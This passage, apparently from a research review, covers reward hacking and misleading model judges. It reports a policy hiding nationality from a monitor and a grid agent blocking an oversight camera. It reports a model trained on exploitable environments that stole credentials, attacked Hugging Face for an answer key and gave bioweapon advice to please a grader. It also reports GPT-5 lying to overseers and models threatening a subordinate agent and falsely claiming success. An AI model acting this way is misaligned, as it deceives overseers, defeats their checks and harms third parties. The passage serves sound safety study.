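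This is good evidence that a policy can get information past a model monitor, but weaker evidence that training with the monitor caused it to hide the information. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary policy still hid the information. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

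The third environment was a simple grid with no language model. An agent earned one point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode was supposed to end when a camera detected the box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's approval was noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a number of steps at which it did well without blocking the camera.

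MONA stops working if the overseer waits to see the outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval. The policy soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which swayed the frozen model. In the delivery example, the reviewer would therefore have to rate the tests before anyone ran the repair against them.

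With MONA, the policy also misses good strategies that the overseer does not recognise. For example, Farquhar and colleagues say it would struggle to learn a move like the one by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first.

MONA also leaves the main problem with judges unsolved. It breaks an agent's task into a series of outputs that a judge scores one at a time, as in tool-like use. The policy still has an incentive to make the judge overrate each output, so flattery and false assurances can still raise its score. The evidence that MONA helps language models on long tasks is still mostly argument, since both language-model environments had only two steps.

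### A model trained on tasks it could cheat on

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access.

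Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, examined whether cheating during training could lead to behaviour like this. They trained a checkpoint of an Opus-sized Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew a model could exploit. These environments are tasks with graders, taken from real training. The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

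The researchers then simulated the recent incidents. In their version of the Hugging Face attack, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved through the computer cluster, and tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face and take over the grader. In another simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus first confirmed that the site appeared real, then attacked it to get the answer key. The checkpoint the researchers started from never made an unauthorised attack.

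Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or in which no misconduct would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. This fits the grader gap that Højmark and colleagues found in o3, whose behaviour followed what it believed its grader would reward.

The study suggests that this difference comes from the grader rather than from whether the model is chatting or acting. To satisfy a grader, Hacker-Opus also gave advice on building biological weapons, and giving advice requires no tools. Its misconduct could therefore appear in a single answer when a grader was present, but tools determined how much further it could go.

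As with the models that Redwood trained to cheat, the comparison with the starting model does not show that cheating was the cause, because more reinforcement learning of any kind might also have changed the model. Released models have been through long reinforcement learning too, and according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, Anthropic did not see comparably dangerous behaviour in them. This is some evidence that long reinforcement learning alone is not the cause, but released models also get safety training, which could explain the difference.

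Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws, so the experiment had a higher share of flawed environments than a normal training run. But such flaws are not rare. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its production environments for about a month to review them. ITmedia reports that Anthropic found reward hacking, broken tasks, misconfiguration or similar problems in more than 10% of them.

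An earlier Anthropic study found that a model behaved differently in chat and in programming. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave the model hints about how to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks, and it began to deceive and to sabotage safety work. Further training on human feedback made it appear aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned when programming. Programming tasks differ from chat in their subject, their tools and often their graders, so this result alone cannot show which of those differences mattered.

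Investigators can learn little about how a model behaves as an agent from its good behaviour in ordinary conversation. Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus is misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not warn of misalignment as severe as the real incidents revealed. It has since added tests that target such behaviour directly, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

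Outside evaluators may have little time for tests like that. The head of an evaluation company says in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that the time for testing a model before release has shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days.

### Lying to models and threatening them

In agentic use, the other parties may be models too, and a policy might treat them worse than it treats people. One experimenter tested this in 2026 by having GPT-5 play Alex, the head of a team at an analytics firm. Alex had wrongly cleared a warning and caused a failure, and an overseer was investigating. If Alex told the truth, the firm might shut it down or reduce its role. The prompt said that the overseer would accept Alex's report without question, so the chance of getting caught should have been the same whoever the overseer was.

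GPT-5 deceived a human overseer in 56% of runs and an AI overseer in 94%. The experimenter then kept the AI overseer and added a director who told Alex about the investigation but took no part in it. GPT-5 lied in 45 of 50 runs with an AI director and 29 of 50 with a human one. This difference is far larger than chance would explain, and suggests that GPT-5's honesty depended on whether a person appeared to be behind the investigation rather than on who read the report.

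When GPT-5 deceived people, it left out its mistake or described the failure as something that happened automatically. About half of its deceptive reports to AI overseers went further, for instance by inventing a review or a company policy.

Other explanations are possible. A firm in which every manager is an AI may seem less realistic, and a model may lie more readily when it thinks a scenario is fictional. The experiment also covered only one model in depth and two similar scenarios. Newer models recognised the tests too often to give useful results, and an older Claude model lied in nearly every run regardless of the overseer. A developer could still easily check for the same effect by telling a policy in some runs that a person relies on the judge's verdict, and comparing how often it makes false claims in those runs and in the others.

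Another experiment from 2026 tested whether models threaten a subordinate that refuses to work. Six models each had to get Atlas, a worker played by Claude Haiku 4.5, to do an office task, but Atlas always politely declined. The tested model could write to Atlas again, report failure or claim success. It labelled each message to Atlas with one of nine levels of pressure, from a plain request to threats against Atlas's existence.

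Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek reached the threats at the top of the ladder in 89 of 120 conversations. Two Claude models did so in none of their first 60 conversations and in one of 60 when the researchers repeated the test. Grok and Gemini were no gentler when Atlas was a copy of themselves, which makes it less likely that the Claude managers held back because Atlas was also a Claude model.

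Authority made threats more common. When the researchers hid the ladder and had a separate model score the messages, the four other companies' models threatened Atlas in 109 of 240 conversations as coordinators of equal rank and in 166 of 240 as managers. An explicit instruction not to coerce Atlas eliminated the threats.

The final report is the part of this experiment closest to misleading a judge. When the researchers gave the models no easy way to report failure, Grok and Gemini each claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations, although Atlas had done nothing. The other four models never did. When the models could easily report failure, Grok's false claims fell to none and Gemini's to one. A test that gives a model no easy way to admit failure can therefore greatly overstate how often it would lie in ordinary use. In the delivery example, the reviewer's form should let the agent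 say that it could not repair the fault, and saying so should earn a higher reward than falsely claiming success.

These experiments measured how models treated other models, but Atlas had no power over the reward. Neither experiment shows whether training against a model judge makes threats or lies more common.

### How much current models differ

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker of risks in AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates over 25 scenarios:

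| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's announcement gives slightly different figures. It reports rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for the five models it names as having the lowest rates, and it lists GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.2 Astra. Any quoted rate therefore needs the exact model version and the date.

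With 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. If every scenario counts equally, each is worth 4 points, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between 0.8% and 4.1%. At least 16 scenarios must have contributed to the 62-point gap between the best and worst models, which is strong evidence of a real difference on this benchmark. It is much weaker evidence about other tasks, because models' manipulation rates varied so much between settings in earlier tests.

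Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. But its *Latest News* page names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its products, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top seven places for reward hacking. This does not show bias, and Nvidia, which developed 12 of the other benchmarks with Gray Swan, had models among the worst performers. Customers could also gain an advantage without any favoritism, because experience with the company's private tests could help a developer do well on similar public ones. Gray Swan publishes its results under terms that let others examine them, and an independent team could check the ranking by writing new scenarios of the same kind.

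### Comparing the two uses directly

None of these experiments trained the same policy against the same judge both to answer questions and to act as an agent. Researchers have measured agents tampering with tests, policies preparing early steps for a later reward, and a model lying more to AI overseers than to human ones. The claim that agentic use makes a model judge easier to mislead overall still rests on argument rather than a direct comparison. It is plausible because an agent can do everything a text-only model can and more, but an agent's log also gives the judge more to check.

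Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model on many repairs like the delivery one, with the same reviewer and the same amount of training. The first copy would return a file and a note. The second would work inside the project and supply its own test results. The third would also work inside the project, but the reviewer would see results only from tests that the agent could not change. A hidden program would check every repair, and the researchers would compare how many faulty repairs the reviewer approved from each copy. If the second copy got far more faulty repairs approved than the other two, the likely cause would be its control over the evidence. If the second and third copies both got far more approved than the first, the more likely cause would be their reports or other changes they made to the project.
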